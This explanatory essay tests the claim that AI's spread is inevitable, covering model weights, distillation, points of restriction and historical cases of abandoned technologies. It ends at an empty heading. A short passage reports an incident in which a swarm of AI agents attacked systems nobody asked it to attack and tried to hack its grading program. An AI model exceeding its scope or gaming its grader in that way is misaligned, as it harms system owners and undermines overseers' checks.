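# Is the Spread of AI Inevitable? The Argument Against Restricting Model Weights, Tested on History

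## What can be restricted, and at which point

The inevitability argument, common in debates about AI policy, is that artificial intelligence (AI) will spread whatever governments and companies do, so restricting it is pointless. Opponents of restrictions use it against measures such as limits on chip sales, a pause in the training of new models and a ban on publishing finished ones. These measures restrict different people and different things, so the argument could be right about one and wrong about another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an AI model is made, what form it takes and how it reaches its users.

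### Weights, training and inference

The dispute is mostly about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write text and computer code and work on tasks in many fields. Each is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers. Every connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next, and these numbers are the model weights. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, similarly defines weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output.

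Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. They run examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a leading model, the first and largest stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

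*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, made six models that it published in November 2026. The largest has about 379 billion weights. To set them, the team first trained the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The team then trained it on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data so that it could handle longer documents, and spent 13 days on post-training to improve it at particular tasks, such as searching and using software tools. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes each, and fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

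Inference means running the finished model. A computer passes a user's question through the weights, which no longer change, to produce an answer. This needs far less computing power than training. The team trained K2-Horizon on servers that each have eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory per chip. A single server therefore has 1,128 gigabytes, more than enough to hold the largest model. That model uses only about 23 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation per answer. The smallest of the six models takes up 2.2 gigabytes, and the team designed it for phones.

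The gap in computing power between training a model and running it has narrowed somewhat. Since about 2024, developers have made models much more capable by letting them produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power at every use. Running one copy of a model still takes a tiny share of the computing power used to train it.

### Open-weight and closed models

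The weights are the result of that expense, so anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay on servers its developer controls, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface that lets their software send requests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to full publication of weights, data and code. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point when the weights become public. Until then, the developer can update safety filters, monitor use, cut off an account or shut the model down. Afterwards, it can do none of this to copies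 that others hold.

People often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but "open-weight" is the narrower term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that someone who has only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it, because that would also take the training code and data. Most developers don't release those. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis of sixteen notable open releases found none that included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The K2-Horizon team went much further and published its training data, logs and code, which help other developers build their next model as well as run this one, though they would still need the chips to train it.

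Ability can also pass from one developer to another without a transfer of weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Imitating good answers takes far fewer resources than reaching the same ability independently, and some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing model, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability. It is also an ordinary technique, and the K2-Horizon team used a version of it to finish its smallest model.

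Distillation makes a capability harder to contain because the student model needs only the teacher's answers, so anyone with enough accounts can use a closed model as a teacher. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, alleged that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale, drawing billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies accepted distillation as legitimate in itself but objected to the misuse of accounts and the evasion of providers' controls. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), similarly concluded that Chinese developers are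 finding more sophisticated ways to train on American models' output, partly to make up for a shortage of chips.

### Diffusion, proliferation and development

Talk of AI "spreading" runs together three processes that a restriction might be meant to slow.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users and places, whether or not it does harm there. For example, a hospital might adopt a model to draft its medical notes. The pace of diffusion depends on more than availability. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists reasons to expect slow adoption at any level of AI capability: regulators have to approve products, lawyers worry about liability, and organisations have to change how they work.

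Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. For example, an attacker might download a model and retrain it until it stops refusing to write malware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) extends the concern to models that are not weapons but could help with AI research, because the more actors can do such research, the harder it is to arrange a pause that all of them observe.

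Development is the making of a new capability, as when a laboratory trains a model stronger than any before it. This can happen without either of the other two, because the laboratory may keep the model to itself, as Google did with one called Flamingo. Equally, the hospital may be adopting a model that is several years old. And if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a closed model, a dangerous capability would have proliferated to one new actor with hardly any diffusion at all. (As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.)

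In practice, the hospital and the attacker may download the same file from the same site, so a rule against publishing it stops both. Much of the disagreement over open-weight models arises because the benefits of diffusion and the dangers of proliferation come together in this way. Diffusion can also cause harm without attackers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how, if one or a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw in them appears in every institution that relies on them. Checking each model separately could easily miss this risk.

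### From chip to user

AI can be restricted at five points: chips, training, the release of weights, access to a hosted model, and use. K2-Horizon can illustrate what each restriction would involve.

A restriction on chips binds the companies that design, make and sell them, and the data centres that rent them out. It does not need the agreement of AI developers. It succeeds if the developers it targets cannot assemble enough chips for a large training run, or can do so only later and at a higher price. A few smuggled servers would not defeat it, because they could not train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). They could run one, however, so a chip restriction that works against training may do little against inference. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) shows that the US government has placed most of its AI export controls on chips and very few on software.

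A restriction on training applies to the small group that already has the chips. Its members would have to accept a limit on what they do in their own data centres and let others check that they comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a restriction, a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt all training above a set amount of computing power. The proposal relies on technical limits in the hardware, a system for tracing chips and legal force, and its premise is that it is liable to collapse if any of these is missing.

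Much then depends on where the limit lies. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at six operations per active weight per token, which for the largest K2-Horizon model gives

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

in pre-training. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have left it alone, and a limit of 10²⁴ would have stopped it. There is a further difficulty, which *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out: because models now gain ability from computing power at inference too, the amount that went into training no longer determines what a model can do. A training limit remains useful there as a first filter, to be combined with controls on inference.

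Once training ends, a developer can publish the model's weights or keep them private. The K2-Horizon team put its weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for such models, under a licence that allows almost any use. In October 2026 the French company Mistral also released the weights of a trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Other developers with comparable models keep theirs private. Because release is a separate decision from training, a government can try to regulate it separately. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes several ways to do so, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls on weights, licences for firms that receive them, and staged release to gradually larger groups. Developers and the sites that host the weights would have to comply, and developers would also have to guard against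 theft. The restriction succeeds if the weights stay with the developer or approved recipients.

NTIA also records the main objections, which are that such restrictions hinder outside research, including safety research, and that if other countries able to build these models do not restrict them too, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. A rule that takes effect after the weights are published can get them removed from the large hosting sites, which will deter casual users, but it cannot remove the copies people have already made.

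For a closed model, the next point at which restrictions can apply is access. The company running the model must comply, and it has many ways to do so. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring usage, capping the number of requests, looking for suspicious patterns, revoking access, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model. The company can also decline to offer the model to the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos over cybersecurity concerns. A restriction on access succeeds if the people it is meant to exclude cannot get the service and the host notices those who get in anyway. With K2-Horizon, little can be restricted at this point, because anyone with a suitable server can host it, and a user whom one company turns away can go to another or run the model at home.

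The last point is use, where the rules apply to anyone who uses a model, such as a hospital, a bank or a fraudster. These rules succeed if harmful conduct becomes rarer or fails, whoever holds the weights. Some developers try to govern use through their licences, with poor results so far. Meta's terms for its open-weight models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. Measures that act on a physical step are more likely to work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from an open-weight model, a stolen one or a textbook.

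So "AI cannot be stopped" may be a claim about any of five things. The free download of K2-Horizon is good evidence that nobody can now take that model back. It is not evidence about whether governments could keep a laboratory from getting the chips for a much stronger successor, or whether a health regulator can make hospitals follow its rules. Even a chip restriction that worked perfectly would not remove any existing copies of K2-Horizon. The points also affect one another. Publishing a model's weights ends control over access to it, and weak control over access lets a developer who is short of chips make up some of the loss by distillation. How much is an empirical question that a chip-smuggling case or a leaked file does not answer.

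## The inevitability argument, premise by premise

People who say that nobody can stop AI seldom spell out all of their reasoning. The versions in circulation add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Whatever is useful and possible gets built.
2. If one actor holds back, a rival will not.
3. Nobody can contain information, and model weights are information.
4. A restriction that only delays a technology is not worth its cost.

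Therefore, restricting AI is pointless.

Premise 1 is that somebody will invent any technology that physics allows and that would earn money or win wars. Premise 2 is that abstaining only changes who builds it. A company that abstains loses customers to a competitor, and a country that abstains may face a better-armed enemy. Premise 3 is that the finished product will spread from its maker to everybody else. A file costs almost nothing to copy, so one theft or one decision to publish is enough.

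These three premises are predictions. Premise 4 is a judgement about value, and a person could accept all the predictions and still reject it.

The conclusion also requires more than one of the predictions. Suppose the United States stops training stronger models and China does not. The stronger model then exists, as premise 2 predicts, but the Chinese government might keep it for its army and intelligence services, in which case criminals would still not have it. So even if China will match American models, it doesn't follow that everyone will have them. That also requires premise 3, which applies only to models that someone has trained.

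### Eventual spread and fast spread

None of the three predictions includes a date, so they can support at most the eventual-spread claim, that any given AI capability will eventually be available to nearly everyone who wants it. Opponents of restrictions usually need the fast-spread claim, that capabilities will spread too soon for any restriction to gain useful time.

A little notation shows why. Suppose a new capability appears in a closed frontier model and would reach nearly everyone L years later if nobody tried to prevent it. A restriction postpones that by d years. It has a cost c, which includes enforcement and whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. Let v(d) be the value of having d more years to prepare. The restriction is worth having if

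v(d) > c

The eventual-spread claim is that L + d is finite. Since d could still be two weeks or twenty years, this claim alone doesn't settle which side of the inequality is larger. The conclusion follows only if we add either the fast-spread claim, that d is close to zero for every restriction anyone could impose, or premise 4, that v(d) is less than c even if d is large.

Patents show that a delay can be valuable even when it is sure to end. A drug patent generally expires twenty years after the company files for it, and then anyone may copy the drug, but companies still spend heavily on patents. With AI, one use for the extra time is fixing software. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and criminals will sooner or later get a model as good, the software's makers would much rather have three years to fix the flaws than three weeks.

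Premise 4 covers every restriction and every length of delay, but an opponent of a particular restriction needs to show only that its drawbacks outweigh the value of the delay. That is a good argument, but it is ordinary cost-benefit analysis and no longer depends much on inevitability.

The two claims are easy to confuse because the eventual one is so hard to deny. The journalist Garrison Lovely separates them in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. He grants that if humanity lasts for many millennia, nobody can rule out that it will eventually build AGI. But he hears the industry saying that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile. He argues that it matters a great deal whether AGI takes five, 20 or 100 years, and that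 people have more control over the timing than the industry admits.

### Who argues what

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stated premise 1 in 2019 when he said, "Technology happens because it is possible." According to Lovely's Guardian essay, he was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, goes further and derives the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. Its manifesto describes an engine of technology and capital that "cannot be stopped".

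The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, make a similar case that relies more on economics. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives mean the course of civilisation "has already been fixed". They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than to a ship's captain. But people dam and divert streams, and governments can change incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that emerging technologies develop where there is money to be made, but concludes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. To answer him, the Mechanize founders would have to show that the incentives are too strong for any government to change.

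In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that stopping the spread of AI would take totalitarian methods because AI, unlike plutonium, consists of mathematics and code, which anyone can learn from free courses and papers. This is premise 3 applied to knowledge of how to build AI. The premise applies less well to a frontier model, which also requires the chips and money described in the previous section.

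Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, accepts most of the argument's predictions but does not draw its conclusion. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and elsewhere explains it by demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Either way, he expects the growth to be almost impossible to control. He offers this as a warning, and the last part of his book proposes ten steps towards containment.

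*The Innovation Trap*, a March 2026 essay in Quillette, is the plainest recent statement of premises 1 and 3. It lists four features of technological development: relentless innovation, "inevitable proliferation", the capacity of every powerful technology for both good and harm, and the inability to recall a technology once it is released. Its main example is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union duplicated within four years and which nine countries now possess. The essay argues that AI should spread more easily because chips circulate far more freely than nuclear materials. It concludes that a worldwide ban "would likely be unenforceable from the start".

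But the same essay says that treaties can slow proliferation even if they rarely prevent it, and that regulation is essential if AI is as risky as many experts think. So it supports the claim that AI will eventually spread, but leaves open whether it will spread quickly. Even in its atomic example, the technology took four years to spread to a single country, which was one of the strongest in the world.

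Two other pieces from 2026 are more concerned with American policy towards China. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* attacks the idea that the United States can keep its lead by controlling chokepoints, the scarce inputs a technology depends on. Chinese firms have kept releasing better open-weight models despite export controls on chips. Their models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The essay accepts that export controls "may buy time", but argues that this time does not decide who leads, which depends more on where engineers want to work and whose tools other countries adopt. This is a limited version of premise 4, in which delay has some value but not the value its supporters expect.

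The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, as something hard to contain, easy to adapt and most dangerous where people use it. It argues that as models proliferate, it matters less whether adversaries can ever get computing power and more whether the systems in use can withstand misuse. It proposes focusing on cloud services, programming interfaces, identity checks and monitoring. This moves the restriction from chips to access and use, so the argument against restricting chips relies on these other restrictions working.

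### What Dario Amodei changed his mind about

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published one of the most forceful statements of premises 1 and 2. By September he was calling for AI companies to slow down.

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. One company's abstaining would hardly delay it, he added, because competitors would get there almost as soon. A joint slowdown by all the companies in democracies, whether agreed or required by law, would not stop authoritarian countries from carrying on. He could not see how anyone would persuade those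 countries to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement.

Even then, Amodei did not accept premise 4. He wanted to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which he thought would slow them for a few years and give democracies a lead they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. So he thought a delay of a few years was both achievable and worthwhile, as long as it applied to the autocracies.

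In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In late July, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

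Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that progress had been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

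His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like its employees have, which Anthropic did without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

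Set beside the January essay, this differs in three ways:

- **Who slows down.** In January it was only the autocracies. In September it was also the leading companies in the democracies, including his own.
- **Whether an agreement among those companies makes sense.** In January he dismissed it, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he proposed one, and argued that companies could gain time in this way without giving up the American lead. The evaluators supply part of the enforcement that he had found missing, though only inside companies that let them in.
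- **What the time is for.** The call for a pause in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, and an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

The last of these has nothing to do with whether AI will spread. In the notation above, Amodei raised his estimate of v(d), the value of a year's delay. A person can therefore go from opposing a slowdown to demanding one without changing their predictions of what rivals will do.

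Much of Amodei's position stayed the same. The September essay explains that pacing does not mean halting training, and that progress will still seem fast. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wanted to keep the export controls on chips. But although "substantially slowing" in January and "pacing" in September could mean different things, he did contradict himself, because in September he asked for a slowdown by agreement among companies in the democracies, which he had ruled out in January.

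### Harmful or impossible

Some of the best-known opposition to restrictions does not rest on inevitability. On 24 July, a group of companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Its first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen's investment firm. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and Axios noted that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

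The letter's signatories mostly argue that restrictions would do harm. Open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices. They create competition, and customers who hold the weights need not depend on a single supplier. Defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find its faults, whereas relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also appeal briefly to premise 2 when they warn against restrictions that "drive innovation overseas".

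This argument is in tension with the inevitability argument, because a restriction that would deprive hospitals and start-ups of open models would have an effect. If everyone will have the models whatever the law is, hospitals and start-ups will have them too and will lose little. The signatories themselves write that a strong AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion" and ask policymakers to act.

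One can hold both views by arguing that the restriction would constrain only people who obey the law. Amodei used this reasoning in the reply he published on Anthropic's website three days after the letter. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people who want to carry out a cyberattack or biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

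He supported three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. He thought the testing would have to be global and include China to work. He accepted much of the letter but not its confident claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the reverse, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise.

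Amodei and the signatories agree that nobody can recall released weights. They disagree about whether to test a model before release and how dangerous it would be afterwards. Those questions are about harm, and neither side answers them by claiming that something is inevitable.

### Restriction by one country

Another common objection is that a country achieves nothing by restricting AI on its own. Just Security applies it to open weights, arguing that an American limit on releases would probably not slow Chinese progress and would steer the world's developers towards Chinese models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applied it to Amodei's September proposal. Bauschard (2026) criticises talk of an AI race in *The Race to What?* but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted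 than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

This is premise 2 with a condition attached. It implies that a restriction might work if the rival joined, so it can be a reason to negotiate. The inevitability argument gives no such reason, because if it is right, an agreement would fail too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, starts from the weakness of acting alone and calls for more restraint than Amodei does. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and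 then to try very hard for an international deal. They would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

The objection that "we can't do this alone" also depends on whom the restriction binds. If the United States limits what American companies may publish, Chinese companies can fill the gap. If it limits the sale of American chips to China, it holds back the rival directly and does not need the rival's consent. Chip controls may still fail because of smuggling or because other suppliers step in, but those are different weaknesses. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on American open-weight models than against chip controls.

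### A view of history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, object to how people arrive at predictions of inevitability. They argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about technological change, which technical knowledge cannot settle. To be certain of the transformation, they say, a person has to be certain that a machine can be intelligent, that people could recognise its intelligence, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They conclude that such certainty depends more on a kind of faith in technology than on science.

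Part of their evidence is that the reasoning is old. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added competition to the theory, arguing that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first. This is an early form of premise 2. Sceptics' forecasts have been no more accurate. Theodore Modis, who held that growth always levels off, expected the share of people using the internet to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now above 90 percent.

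The charge is strongest against premise 1, especially in the Mechanize founders' sweeping form. It has much less force against premise 3, since anyone can observe that people copy files. Fisher and Severini were writing about the arrival of AGI, not the spread of existing models. Some of the doubts they collected have also become less convincing since January 2025. They cited the worry that models trained on human work would only reproduce it, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that no human had.

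They also argue that the belief reinforces itself, because competitors who think AGI is coming anyway will do anything to reach it first. If that is right, the outcome depends on what people believe, so it is not inevitable in the sense the argument requires, which is that it would happen whatever anyone did. But the difference may be small for a single government that cannot change the beliefs of others.

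Other critics point to the motives behind the argument. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, calls it the latest version of technological determinism, the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. He notes that AI companies have an obvious interest in it because their business depends on people adopting the technology. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, written about earlier technologies, says that people who make such forecasts earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audience gets the comfort of believing the future is already settled. In The Guardian, Lovely suspects that talk of inevitability lets the industry avoid defending AGI on its merits to a public that mostly does not want it.

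These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. A locksmith who says a customer's old lock is easy to pick may be right, even though he has a new one to sell. People on both sides also have interests at stake. Andreessen accused some of those who warn about AI of being executives who would profit from rules that keep out new competitors, and Karpf points out that Amodei asked for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race. If we rejected arguments because the people making them had an interest in the conclusion, we would have to reject those of nearly everyone in this debate. Premises 1 to 3 are generalisations about technologies that already have a history, so we can test them against that history regardless of who puts them forward.

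## Does everything useful get built? Technologies delayed or abandoned

Premise 1 of the inevitability argument, that whatever is useful and possible gets built, is a form of technological determinism. Scholars tend to use that term as a criticism, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe have each developed a careful version. Bostrom's version is about what humanity will be able to do in the very long run, and Dafoe's explains why some technologies are hard to refuse.

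### Determinism in its careful forms

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, that unless research and development effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints. He argues that funding and fashion affect which capabilities come sooner, but general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected ones easier too, until they take only a tiny effort to develop.

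He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might continue doing research indefinitely and never develop a technology they could have developed, even though it was the only route to an important capability.

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices. The end of the airship is no exception to it, because airliners still let people fly across an ocean. It also doesn't predict that every capability will be used, since Bostrom notes that people may obtain one and never use it. Because the conjecture has no deadline, its defenders can always reply that it is still early, so no list of abandoned technologies could refute it.

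Dafoe argued in 2015 that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look. Close up, engineers, officials and customers choose between designs for all sorts of reasons. Over long periods and across many societies, those reasons matter less, because military and economic competition leaves the technologies that gave their users an advantage, whether or not anyone liked them. A society with a better weapon or a more productive way of farming can conquer its neighbours, outgrow them or frighten them into copying it, while a society that refuses the innovation falls behind.

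This theory implies that some technologies are much easier to refuse than others. Competition makes refusal risky when a technology makes its owner stronger than a rival who lacks it. There is little pressure to adopt a technology when its benefits go to the whole world or to people who have no say in the decision, and the pressure weakens when a society has no dangerous rivals.

Even strong competition may not determine which of several designs wins. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, outlines the evidence on both sides. New technologies combine older ones, so the possibilities are numerous, and inventors explore them haphazardly. A few designs get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the later investment. On the other hand, the useful possibilities may be few, and different lines of research may arrive at the same regularities of nature. Evidence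 that accidents affect which designs win counts against the Mechanize founders' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's conjecture.

### Maas's survey of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has searched history for technologies that people delayed, declined to build or gave up. He collected about 160 candidate cases, though he said many needed much more analysis. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection and sorts the delays by their apparent causes.

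| Apparent cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the opportunity | Weavers had worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733 |
| Investors were unsure of the law | For centuries the English neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them |
| Local taste | Electric cars lost their equal share of the American market after the 1900s as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine |
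| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years |
| Infighting | Political and bureaucratic quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles |
| Earlier investment | Funding and hardware favoured other approaches to AI, which may have set neural networks back by decades |

Few of these cases involved a decision to hold back. The flying shuttle came late because nobody had thought of it. The sawmills are more instructive, since belief in a law against them, without any enforcement, kept investors away from a profitable machine.

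Maas also lists technologies that people planned or even started, then abandoned. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a national computer network that might have become an early internet. The United States gave up Project Westford, which had put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Cost and fear of accidents ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, closed a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as simulations of nuclear explosions. Many of the other cases are weapons, which are a harder test of restraint because a rival may go ahead alone.

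The motives vary, and Maas admits they can be hard to establish. Some decision-makers thought, rightly or wrongly, that a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Political instability, institutional quarrels or diplomatic bargaining ended other projects. He finds only "a few cases" in which people seem to have stopped out of real concern about risk, treaty commitments, their country's standing or public pressure. He still thinks the record is better than rational self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected.

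How much a case weakens premise 1 depends on why the technology was delayed or abandoned. A technology dropped because it did not work is not a counterexample, since the premise covers only useful ones. A useful project that ended in a bureaucratic quarrel is a counterexample, but it is little help to a government that wants to restrict a technology on purpose. The relevant cases for such a government are those in which people gave up something valuable because they thought it was dangerous or wrong.

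### Technologies that someone had reason to want

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks only for cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has investigated three candidates in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

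AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives order-of-magnitude estimates of the value of several delayed or abandoned technologies. It estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. For nuclear power, the estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. For challenge trials, it is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic alone.

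One form of geoengineering would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still opposed the idea, funding agencies followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place.

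Heninger concludes that large countries hold back from solar geoengineering mainly because nobody has shown it to be safe. That evidence is missing because opponents have prevented the experiments. Restraint of this kind can last a long time, but it depends on a fairly small community of scientists continuing to agree, and investors can fund development without them. In October 2025 Stardust, a start-up that hopes to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million.

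Nuclear energy is different because dozens of countries built reactors, and restraint came country by country. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France got most of its electricity from reactors. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how restrictions on building also slowed improvement. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, as new technologies normally do. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, engineers learned less, and costs stayed high. In the United States, safety oversight made construction about ten times more expensive. A restriction can thus slow a technology's improvement, so its later failure in the market isn't good evidence that it was never worth having.

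Rick Korzekwa, who wrote that summary for AI Impacts, raises the main doubt about all three cases himself. Society would have gained a great deal, but it is unclear who could have captured the gains. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone who breathes it, but the electricity company earns nothing from their better health. So he cannot tell whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This matters on Dafoe's theory because competition rewards only the gains that an actor can keep. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes those two cases weaker evidence that anyone could restrain AI.

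### Human challenge trials

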